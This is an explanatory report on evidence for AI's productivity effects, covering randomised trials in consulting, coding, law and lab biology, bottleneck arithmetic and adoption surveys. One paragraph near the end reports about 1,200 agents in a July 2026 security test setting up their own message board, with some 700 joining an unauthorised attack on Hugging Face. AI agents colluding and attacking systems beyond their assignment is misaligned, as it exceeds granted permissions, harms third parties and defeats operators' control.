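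The grades suggest that this happened, at least for quality. With the control group included, grades on analytical tasks rose by about 0.4 points for each year of progress. Among AI users alone, grades did not rise with the computing used to train the model, another measure of progress. Ten times more training computing was associated with AI users taking 6 per cent less time, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Merali's split of the yearly gain, 56 per cent from more computing and 44 per cent from better methods, depends on this uncertain estimate.

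When the models worked alone, their grades rose with training, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the best models handed in worse work than the models would have produced alone. The pay scheme may explain part of this, since nobody earned more for a 7 than for a 5. But if the pattern is common, employers won't get the full benefit of higher benchmark scores while staff rewrite the output to their own standard.

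### From minutes saved to a national forecast

Merali uses the experiment to forecast that AI could raise American productivity by about 20 per cent over ten years. The method comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu and multiplies three numbers:

share of tasks AI can affect × gain on those tasks × labour's share of costs = 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%

The first and last numbers come from earlier research, and the middle one comes from the experiment. Merali starts from a finding that AI raised basic pay per minute, excluding bonuses, by 81.3 per cent. He then assumes that the time per task keeps falling by 8 per cent a year. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, a task would take 0.92⁵ = 0.66 of the time it takes now, so workers would produce 1.813 / 0.66 = 2.75 times as much per hour as people without AI, a gain of 175 per cent.

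The forecast's main weakness is that Merali enters a 175 per cent rise in output into a formula that needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 per cent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64 per cent less time on each task. Using 0.64 instead of 1.75 gives a national gain of about 7 per cent.

The 81.3 per cent is also too high. It is the average gain divided by the pay rate of a single reference group of participants. Measured against everyone who worked without AI, the gain was 50 per cent, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute.

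Even 50 per cent overstates how much time AI saved. The average task took 1,600 seconds without AI and about 1,500 with it, a saving of 6 per cent that could be due to chance. Both figures can be right because average pay per minute gives a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly. Suppose two people without AI each take 25 minutes to earn $15, which is $0.60 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other 37. Their average pay per minute rises by 59 per cent, to $0.95, but together they save only three minutes out of 50, which is the gain to the economy.

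| Number entered for the gain on each task | Value | National gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Merali's rise in output | 1.751 | 19.9% |
| The same rise, as a saving in time | 0.636 | 7.2% |
| Starting from 50% more pay per minute | 0.561 | 6.4% |
| Starting from 6% less time | 0.382 | 4.3% |
| 6% less time and no further progress | 0.063 | 0.7% |

Most of the 4.3 per cent in the fourth row comes from the assumption that time per task falls by 8 per cent every year, and that trend is uncertain for the reasons above. The forecast also applies results from 26-minute tasks to a fifth of the economy's work, assumes that AI is always cheap enough to use, and leaves out whether the rest of a job can keep up with the faster part. But Merali points out that AI may speed up research, which the formula leaves out, and current agents can do far more than the chatbots in the experiment. The 20 per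 cent figure is therefore unreliable and could be too high or too low.

### Coding and METR's trials

The best-known trial in programming found that AI made people slower. Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. A typical project had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

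The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for forecasts, and they predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. This fits GDPval's formula, in which a model slows people down if they reject most of its work. The slowdown was also greater on tasks the developers knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could save a lot of time.

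METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

| Trial | Developers | Time with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
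| From August 2025, new | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later ranges include zero. METR (2026), which reported them, called the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

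This kind of selection leaves out the largest gains. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the others, so the true saving is 25 per cent. If the developer keeps three of those five out of the trial, the measured saving is 14 per cent. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

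In early 2026, METR turned to a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they put their work at only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would do. Even the lower figures are probably too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were about themselves, reported the smallest gains of any group.

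Company records give a better idea of what current agents do, although they are not randomised. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which gave them access to Claude Code and its own Copilot CLI early this year. Engineers who took up either tool merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. (A pull request is a set of proposed changes, and merging it adds them to the shared code.) The increase lasted through the four months of the study, which is evidence against a novelty effect. Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the gain is relative to using those tools, not to working without AI. But engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, the researchers work for a company that sells one, and a merged pull request may be worth very little.

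*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares successive kinds of AI coding tool using records of more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by 40 per cent, and the total effect grew to 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, because people still had to review and release the code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report no significant change in merged pull requests in some randomised trials at companies and a clear increase in one.

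The evidence as a whole suggests that coding agents now save many developers time, but no trial has established how much. The 19 per cent slowdown shouldn't be quoted as a finding about current tools.

### Legal analysis, and the nearest evidence on finance

Legal trials have produced more consistent gains. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) ran the first, with GPT-4, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Schwarcz and colleagues then tested o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal assistant that looks up sources. That trial involved 127 students from two law schools, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). In July 2026, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested a tool they had built with judges and court attorneys in Los Angeles, in *AI Assistance for Human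 Review of Default Judgments*.

| Trial | Law students | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 59 | Large gains | Slight, uneven gains |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | Productivity up by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks | Better in four of six tasks |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | 25.9% faster | 6.0% more accurate |

The first trial found little improvement in quality and the next two found clear improvement, as you would expect from better models. The tasks and students also differed, so better models may not explain all of the change. If quality had stayed the same, a productivity gain of 50 to 130 per cent would mean that people spent 33 to 57 per cent less time.

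Worledge and colleagues studied an unusually practical task, the review of default judgments, which courts give when one side, often a person in debt, never responds to the case. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 such judgments and found that 4 per cent had defects so serious that the court should not have granted them. Their AI assistant gives a recommendation on whether each requirement is met and highlights the passages behind its answer so that the reviewer can check them. It helped most with requirements that meant searching long documents, where it cut errors by up to 62 per cent.

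How a tool presents its answer may matter as much as the model behind it. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30 per cent, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

The three trials also show that a model can help people even if it scores low on a benchmark, because a person can correct the errors in a draft and keep the rest. Even the best models fail most of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, yet students gained a great deal from much older models.

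The gains for practising lawyers are less clear. All the participants in these three trials were students working on set assignments without a client. The students who reviewed default judgments had more time than court staff do, so a court with four minutes per case might gain accuracy but save no time. Worledge and colleagues were also testing their own product. They mention one study of practising lawyers, which found substantial time savings, but it had only four participants and did not measure changes in accuracy.

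Merali's experiment is the nearest evidence for finance. One of the managers' tasks was to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece, using two long reports from the International Monetary Fund. Participants had to find the share of Greek bank loans in default, the path of government debt and the current interest rate. This resembles work done at banks and investment firms. But Merali recruited consultants, data analysts and managers, and the tasks took less than an hour, so the results don't show whether AI makes an investment analyst faster at building a financial model, the skill that several finance benchmarks test.

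### Laboratory biology

AI does well on written biology tests, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also helps beginners in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. The tasks included growing human cells and copying DNA, and together they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, because the researchers wanted to know whether AI makes dangerous skills easier to acquire.

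Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, but there were signs of a smaller one. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling their results, they estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

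The participants' experience suggests why the models' knowledge helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to hold a pipette. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the copying task, and beginners did not know enough to notice.

The trial is good evidence that strong scores on written tests don't turn quickly into skill at a laboratory bench. It is weak evidence about professional science, because a trained biologist already has the manual skills and can spot a wrong sequence. The trial also didn't cover data analysis, the part of the work that GeneBench Pro tests.

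### Why trials can be wrong in both directions

A trial of an old model can understate what people gain now. Newer models save much more time by GDPval's formula because they need less correction. Agents also now do steps that people in the early trials had to do themselves. And people improve with practice, which a trial lasting a few hours doesn't capture.

Short trials on selected tasks err the other way, by overstating AI's gains. Researchers need tasks that fit into an hour and can be graded, which favours the same clear, self-contained work as benchmarks do. The trials also end when participants hand in their work, so the results don't count errors found months later or the trouble colleagues have maintaining the code. The time saved is also a smaller share of a full working week, which includes meetings, interruptions and half-defined problems.

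These errors don't reliably cancel out, so a firm learns more from running its own small trial than from adjusting the results of someone else's. Staff should list their tasks before a coin flip decides which ones will be done with AI. They should count the time spent on corrections, including later ones, and a colleague should grade the work without knowing which of it involved AI. The firm also has to require people to do tasks even when they dislike the result of the coin flip, or it will run into the same problem as METR.

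The trial also has to be large enough. With 246 tasks, METR's range was 37 points wide, from 2 to 39 per cent. Halving that width would take about a thousand tasks, because it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. A firm that tries AI on 20 tasks could notice if it tripled people's speed, but couldn't tell a 10 per cent gain from a 10 per cent loss.

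## Calculating what faster tasks do for total output

Suppose AI makes 60 per cent of the hours in a job four times faster and doesn't help with the rest. The job now takes 0.40 + 0.60 / 4 = 0.55 of its old time, so output per hour is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8 times what it was. If reviewing the AI's work takes a further 10 per cent of the original hours, the job takes 0.65 of its old time and output per hour is only about 1.5 times what it was. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program.

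| Speed of AI on its part of the job | AI helps with 60% of hours, no review | 60% of hours, review takes 10% | 80% of hours, review takes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 4 times faster | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 times faster | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Instant | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

With review time included, output doubles if an instant AI helps with 60 per cent of the hours, or if an AI that is only four times faster helps with 80 per cent. So it matters whether AI's gains are broad. Once a model is reasonably fast at part of a job, extending it to more of the job usually raises output more than making it faster.

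The calculation assumes that the other tasks take as long as before, which isn't always true. *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code instantly and debugging takes as long as before, eight hours of work shrinks to four. But people debug their own code faster than code they have never seen. If debugging the AI's code takes five hours, output per hour is 1.6 times the old figure, and if it takes eight, the AI saves no time. The programmer would gain much more if AI could then debug as well, so automating the second half of a job can raise output more than automating the first.

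Output also depends on what people do with the time they save. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending it mostly on more research. For someone working 45 hours a week, that would mean about 18 per cent more work in the same time. The scientists estimated their own savings, though, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

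### Two forecasts from one formula

For the whole economy, Merali's forecast used a method that Daron Acemoglu had applied in 2024 to American total factor productivity over the next ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year. It includes a factor that Merali left out, the share of affected tasks that are worth automating:

gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of costs

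The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the inputs of both 2024 papers. The last column of the table shows how Acemoglu's forecast changes when one of Aghion and Bunel's inputs replaces his.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's forecast with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
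| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

- Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

In Acemoglu's version, firms find it worthwhile to use AI on only 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks. It cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27 per cent, and labour is about half of all costs, so total costs fall by less than 1 per cent. In an economy roughly the size of America's, producing $30 trillion a year, that would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, compared with about $2 trillion for Aghion and Bunel's figure.

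The two papers' forecasts differ tenfold, although no single input differs by more than a factor of three, because the inputs are multiplied together. On a logarithmic scale, which suits multiplied inputs, the share of tasks AI can affect accounts for about 47 per cent of the gap, the share worth automating for 33 per cent, and the cost saving for 17 per cent. The gap therefore comes mostly from different estimates of how much work AI will do, and much less from different estimates of how much it will save on that work.

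A third set of inputs comes from a 2026 paper on Anthropic's website by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues. Over six years, they get gains of 0.7 per cent in their modest scenario, 3.1 per cent in the substantial one and 13.4 per cent in the extreme one. The modest gain is close to Acemoglu's result but arrives four years sooner. The extreme scenario assumes that AI affects half of all tasks and that firms use it in 60 per cent of the cases where it could help.

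Comparing the papers requires checking their units. Korinek and colleagues measure the saving in logarithms, so their middle value of 0.45 is a cost reduction of 36 per cent, or 57 per cent more output for the same cost. Entering 57 per cent in the formula as the cost saving would repeat Merali's mistake.

### What newer evidence changes

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 most clearly affects estimates of the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, AI that interprets images, and reflected the high cost of building a system for one firm. Many customers share the cost of training a general model, so tasks too small to justify their own system may now be worth automating. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, the cost formula gives about $160 per GDPval task, even if the AI itself costs $18, compared with $361 for the expert alone. Results on the Remote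 Labor Index are less favourable, since a client who sent every project to Claude Fable 5 could pay more than one who hired freelancers from the start.

Asking only whether a task is worth automating is also too crude, because a firm might give AI the routine part and leave the rest to staff. *Automation Is Not a Switch*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes research by Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and others that includes this option of partial automation. Counting partly automated tasks raises the share worth automating but lowers the average saving, so a forecaster shouldn't use the same evidence to raise both inputs.

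The share of tasks that AI can affect has probably risen too. Acemoglu's 20 per cent comes from a 2023 assessment of what language models and software built on them could speed up, made before agents could work through a folder of spreadsheets. But Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent is hard to support with the evidence so far, because benchmarks barely cover management, dealing with people or physical work, which together make up a large part of the economy.

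The evidence on cost savings is more mixed. Acemoglu's 27 per cent is the average of two early results, 14 per cent in customer support and 40 per cent in writing. The legal trials found bigger savings on some tasks, while METR's later data on programmers are too unreliable to settle the question. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, the economist Alex Imas considers it too early for agents such as Claude Code to show up in the data.

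If AI could affect 35 per cent of tasks, half of those were worth automating, the saving was 33 per cent and labour's share was 55 per cent, the gain would be 3.2 per cent. These inputs are guesses that fit the evidence above, and raising each of the first three by only a fifth would increase the gain to 5.5 per cent.

### Weak links

The formula keeps each task's weight fixed however cheap the task becomes. That is accurate enough for small savings, but for large ones the result depends on how well tasks can replace one another. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argues that production has weak links, meaning that when a product needs many steps, the worst of them limits how cheap and good it can be. The economist Michael Kremer had earlier called this the O-ring theory, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

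Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one thing can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if one task becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use only about 5 per cent more of it relative to the other. Such tasks are complements. Drafting a contract and negotiating it are an example, since extra drafts are no use without someone to agree the terms.

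Take two equally important tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, and let *a* and *b* be the amount of each that gets done, both starting at 1. Total output is

2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

If AI makes one task ten times faster and the same people stay on each task, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1) = 1.8 times its original level. If AI makes the task infinitely fast, output only doubles. A tenfold speedup therefore delivers most of the possible gain, and further speedups add little.

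But if running AI takes fewer people, the rest can move to the task that limits output. The table compares this with the case where people stay on the same tasks, and adds a third case where tasks replace each other more easily, with an elasticity of 1.

| Speed at the automated task | People stay put | People move to the other task | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.048 | 1.048 | 1.049 |
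| 4 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | No limit |

At 1.1 times the speed, all three assumptions give almost the same answer, so weak links hardly affect forecasts as small as Acemoglu's, but they greatly affect predictions that AI will multiply the size of the economy. Someone who expects a hundredfold improvement at half of all tasks to make output grow tenfold is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the tasks can replace one another fairly easily.

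Weak links don't limit output permanently either. Suppose a product takes ten equally important tasks and the same people stay on each. Output doubles when AI makes five of the tasks instant, and reaches 5 times its original level with eight and 10 times with nine. Economic effects can therefore stay small through years of impressive progress and then grow quickly as AI reaches the last few tasks. Slow growth now would be weak evidence that later effects will be small.

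### How firms can get round a bottleneck

Firms can change the tasks themselves as well as move people between them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person does each step alone or with AI's help, or AI does it alone. Consecutive steps that AI does alone form a chain, and firms choose how to combine the steps into tasks and jobs.

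An invented example shows why the grouping matters. A report has six steps, and each takes a person an hour. AI does steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 well but step 3 poorly, and someone needs 20 minutes to check the output each time it comes back from AI.

- If a person does steps 3 and 6, AI's work comes back twice. The report takes 120 minutes of work and 40 minutes of checking, or 160 minutes.
- If AI also does step 3, its work comes back once, but correcting the weak step takes an extra 30 minutes. The report takes 60 minutes of work and 50 minutes of checking and correction, or 110 minutes.

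The firm saves time by letting AI do a step that AI does badly. A forecast that adds up the savings on steps where AI is good would leave out this saving, as well as the cost of redesigning the work. American factories took decades to redesign their work after electric power arrived.

AI may also create work that nobody could afford before. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models AI that makes it easier for managers to coordinate people, so each manager can supervise more staff and firms create new tasks. The gains in this model may be broad or go mainly to a few star managers, so a large rise in output wouldn't necessarily reach most workers.

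Finally, AI may become able to do the task that is now the bottleneck, as happened with debugging in the programming example. This is the strongest reply to the weak-link argument, because the same general improvements that speed up one task could speed up the next. But it applies less well to work that takes time for reasons other than thinking, such as growing cells, getting a planning permit or waiting for a customer to decide.

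### Two thresholds, competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to whole firms. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, which Shane Legg co-founded. They separate competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others as a firm grows). Their model is theoretical, and they stress that its scenarios aren't forecasts.

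In their worked example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. To find a firm's competence, they apply the formula above, with an elasticity of 0.5, to its members' average scores. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI with a competence of 2 would outperform any coder or writer working alone but produce much less than a mixed team.

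This is one explanation of why AI can do well on tests without changing the economy much. Benchmarks usually compare one AI with one person, but firms compete as teams. For example, the model's coordinators score 1 at both coding and writing, so any test of individual skill would rank them last. Yet adding two of them to the twelve specialists raises total output from 165 to 182, and they earn nearly ten times what they could get outside the firm.

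Coordination determines how large a firm should grow. In the example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

competence × *e*^(1.75*m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

where *c* is the workers' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone informed and working towards the same goal, which keeps rising as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker peaks when *m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1.

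| Average coordination | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 (human coordinators) | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for the best firm size doesn't include competence, so an AI that became ten times as competent would produce ten times as much per copy, but its firms would stay as small as before. When coordination is above 1, each extra worker makes the others more productive, so one giant AI firm can undercut all others in a large enough market. In a small market, it would run out of customers before it gained much from its size, and human firms could survive.

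According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), better task skills bring gradual change, while better coordination may bring abrupt change. The paper illustrates this with two paths. In both, people can earn 1 outside the firm and a copy of the AI also costs 1.

When the AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4 and its coordination stays at 0.96, a mixed firm gradually replaces all its specialists. When the AI's skills stay at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, and then they all lose them at once. This happens even though the AI is still less competent than a mixed human team (4 against 5), because AI firms can grow to about eleven members, and at that size each AI produces roughly as much as a person in a human team of six.

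The sudden job losses therefore come well before the threshold of 1, which concerns firm size. Someone watching for giant AI companies as a warning sign could miss the earlier job losses. The exact numbers mean little, because Imas and colleagues chose the formula for illustration and call it a little ad hoc. Nobody has measured coordination on this scale for real firms or AI systems.

The evidence they cite suggests that AI is still poor at coordination. In one study, systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because of lost information, conflicting goals and weak checking. In another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. Both studies date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the latest agents. In a September 2026 interview, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs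 to coordination between agents.

There are also signs of improvement. Agent Team raised the scores of Apodex 1.1 by 3 to 8 points, though it used more computing. In another case, agents organised themselves in large numbers, but not on the work their developers had assigned. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately in a security test set up their own message board. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues describe this as a breakdown in control.

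### Scenarios for research output

EconoTimes reported the Imas model together with scenarios in which AI raises research output up to 15-fold. Those scenarios come from a separate study, Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude*, published on 5 November 2026, five days after the date on the Imas paper. Its lead authors are Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff. Ben Jones, who studies the economics of innovation, is a different person from Charles Jones, who made the weak-link argument, though both stress bottlenecks.

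The researchers analysed about 207,000 sessions in which people used Claude for research in August and September 2026, and surveyed 528 researchers. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the study used an AI model to judge how well AI could do each research task, then put the results into an economic model. The study's researchers call the results scenarios that depend on assumptions, not forecasts.

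| Scenario | Statistics and computer science | Chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers make full use of what AI can do now | About 2 times the output | Smaller gains, because of laboratory work |
| AI does all the work that isn't physical | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

In the first scenario, AI would take over between 27 and 52 per cent of researchers' hours, with a median of 38 per cent, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese press report. By the bottleneck calculation, if AI took over 38 per cent of the hours without adding review time, output would be 1 / 0.62 = 1.6 times as high. At 52 per cent, it would be 2.1 times as high. For output to rise 16-fold, only about 6 per cent of the old work could remain. A gain of three to four times would leave 25 to 33 per cent, which is plausible for fields that depend on experiments.

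Current use is far from the first scenario. Researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, which those surveyed considered most important. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar concentration among 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT, with reading and writing making up over half of the average scientist's messages about research. Each company studied the users of its own product, but their similar findings are somewhat reassuring.

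Bottlenecks have already started to move. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the researchers surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They also wanted more help checking AI's output. So AI has sped up thinking more than testing, as the weak-link argument predicts.

### How gains in science would reach the economy

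Research and development costs about 3.5 per cent of American GDP. If AI cut that cost by 38 per cent and nothing else changed, the economy would make a one-time saving of about 1.3 per cent of GDP. Science matters more than this because many people can use the same result at once. A better battery or statistical method raises output in every firm that adopts it. The forecasting formula treats an hour of a scientist's work like any other hour, so it leaves this effect out.

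To roughly estimate the size of the effect, suppose productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, with a tenth of that growth coming from discoveries in computing and statistics and three tenths from discoveries in chemistry and biology. Suppose also that growth rises in proportion to research output.

- *Full use of current AI.* Output doubles in computing and statistics only, so growth rises to 1.1 per cent a year. After ten years, productivity is about 1 per cent higher than it would have been, which is more than Acemoglu's whole forecast.
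- *AI does all non-physical work.* Output rises 15-fold in computing and statistics and 3.5-fold in chemistry and biology. Growth rises to 3.15 per cent a year, and after ten years productivity is about 23 per cent higher.

The shares are invented, and the assumption of proportional growth is almost certainly too generous. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, explains that an influential model by Paul Romer made growth proportional to the number of researchers, but the United States now has many more researchers than in the 1950s and 1960s and its productivity grows more slowly. Many economists think discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. If so, doubling research output would raise growth by less than the calculation suggests, and the increase would fade as researchers used up the easier discoveries.

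More research output may not mean more discovery, either. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes what Kapoor and Narayanan call a production-progress gap. The number of publications has grown enormously over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. AI could widen the gap if it makes papers easier to write but not experiments easier to run. Doubling research output would do little for anyone's productivity if the increase were mainly extra papers.

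The calculation could also be too low, because it leaves out AI's effect on AI research, which is mostly computing and has few physical steps apart from building and running the machines. It also assumes that AI doesn't change the physical steps. In the survey that EconoTimes reported, about 40 per cent of researchers who actively use AI expected models to carry out entire projects without human direction by 2030. Projects that need a laboratory would also need robots or technicians.

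In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Ben Jones identifies three things that determine the effect in any field: the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Drug development shows why bottlenecks are so important. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI made design instant, a new drug would arrive in eight years instead of ten, so a company could develop 1.25 times as many in the same time. But if AI's designs were also better, so that one in five passed the tests instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. AI could then do more for patients and the economy by choosing better candidates than by finding them faster.

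## Checking which firms use AI and what they get from it

Faster tasks raise national output only if many firms use AI and benefit from it. Surveys put AI use at work anywhere from 16 to 69 per cent, but they measure different things. The lower figure is the share of American employees who use AI every day, and the higher one is the share of firms in four rich countries that use it at all. A firm counts as using AI whether one employee asks a chatbot for a slogan or agents process its invoices all day.

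### Why adoption figures differ

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and about a quarter used AI in the latest survey, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys senior executives. The polling company Gallup surveys employees, most recently in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). For the euro area, *AI, jobs and prices* (Meyer, 2026) analyses a European Central Bank (ECB) consumer survey, and Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports the main figures.

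| Who answered | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 25% |
| Executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| US employees | Using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees | Using AI at work daily | 16% |
| Employed people in the euro area | Using AI at least weekly | 44% |
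| Employed people in the euro area | Using AI daily | About 18% |

Small changes in a survey question can change the answer a lot. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it replaced those words with "any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10 to 17 per cent, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains. The share rose because many firms already used AI for marketing, administration or finance, which the old question left out. A chart that joins the two series would wrongly show a surge in adoption.

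The new question probably still misses some AI use. The European Union's equivalent survey lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and language generation, and asks firms about each. European firms are on average five times as likely to use AI for any purpose as to use it for production. If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34 per cent of American firms would already have been using AI in early 2025, twice what the new question found months later. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that fewer people say yes to a general question with a few examples than to a specific list.

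Surveys also differ in how they weight firms. The Census share gives a two-person café the same weight as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. According to the St. Louis Fed, weighting also explains much of the gap between the Census figure and the 69 per cent that executives reported.

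Correct figures for AI use can differ widely. For example, an invented economy has 90 small firms with 10 employees each and 10 large firms with 210 each, or 3,000 employees in total. 18 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, and a quarter of the staff at those firms use it every day.

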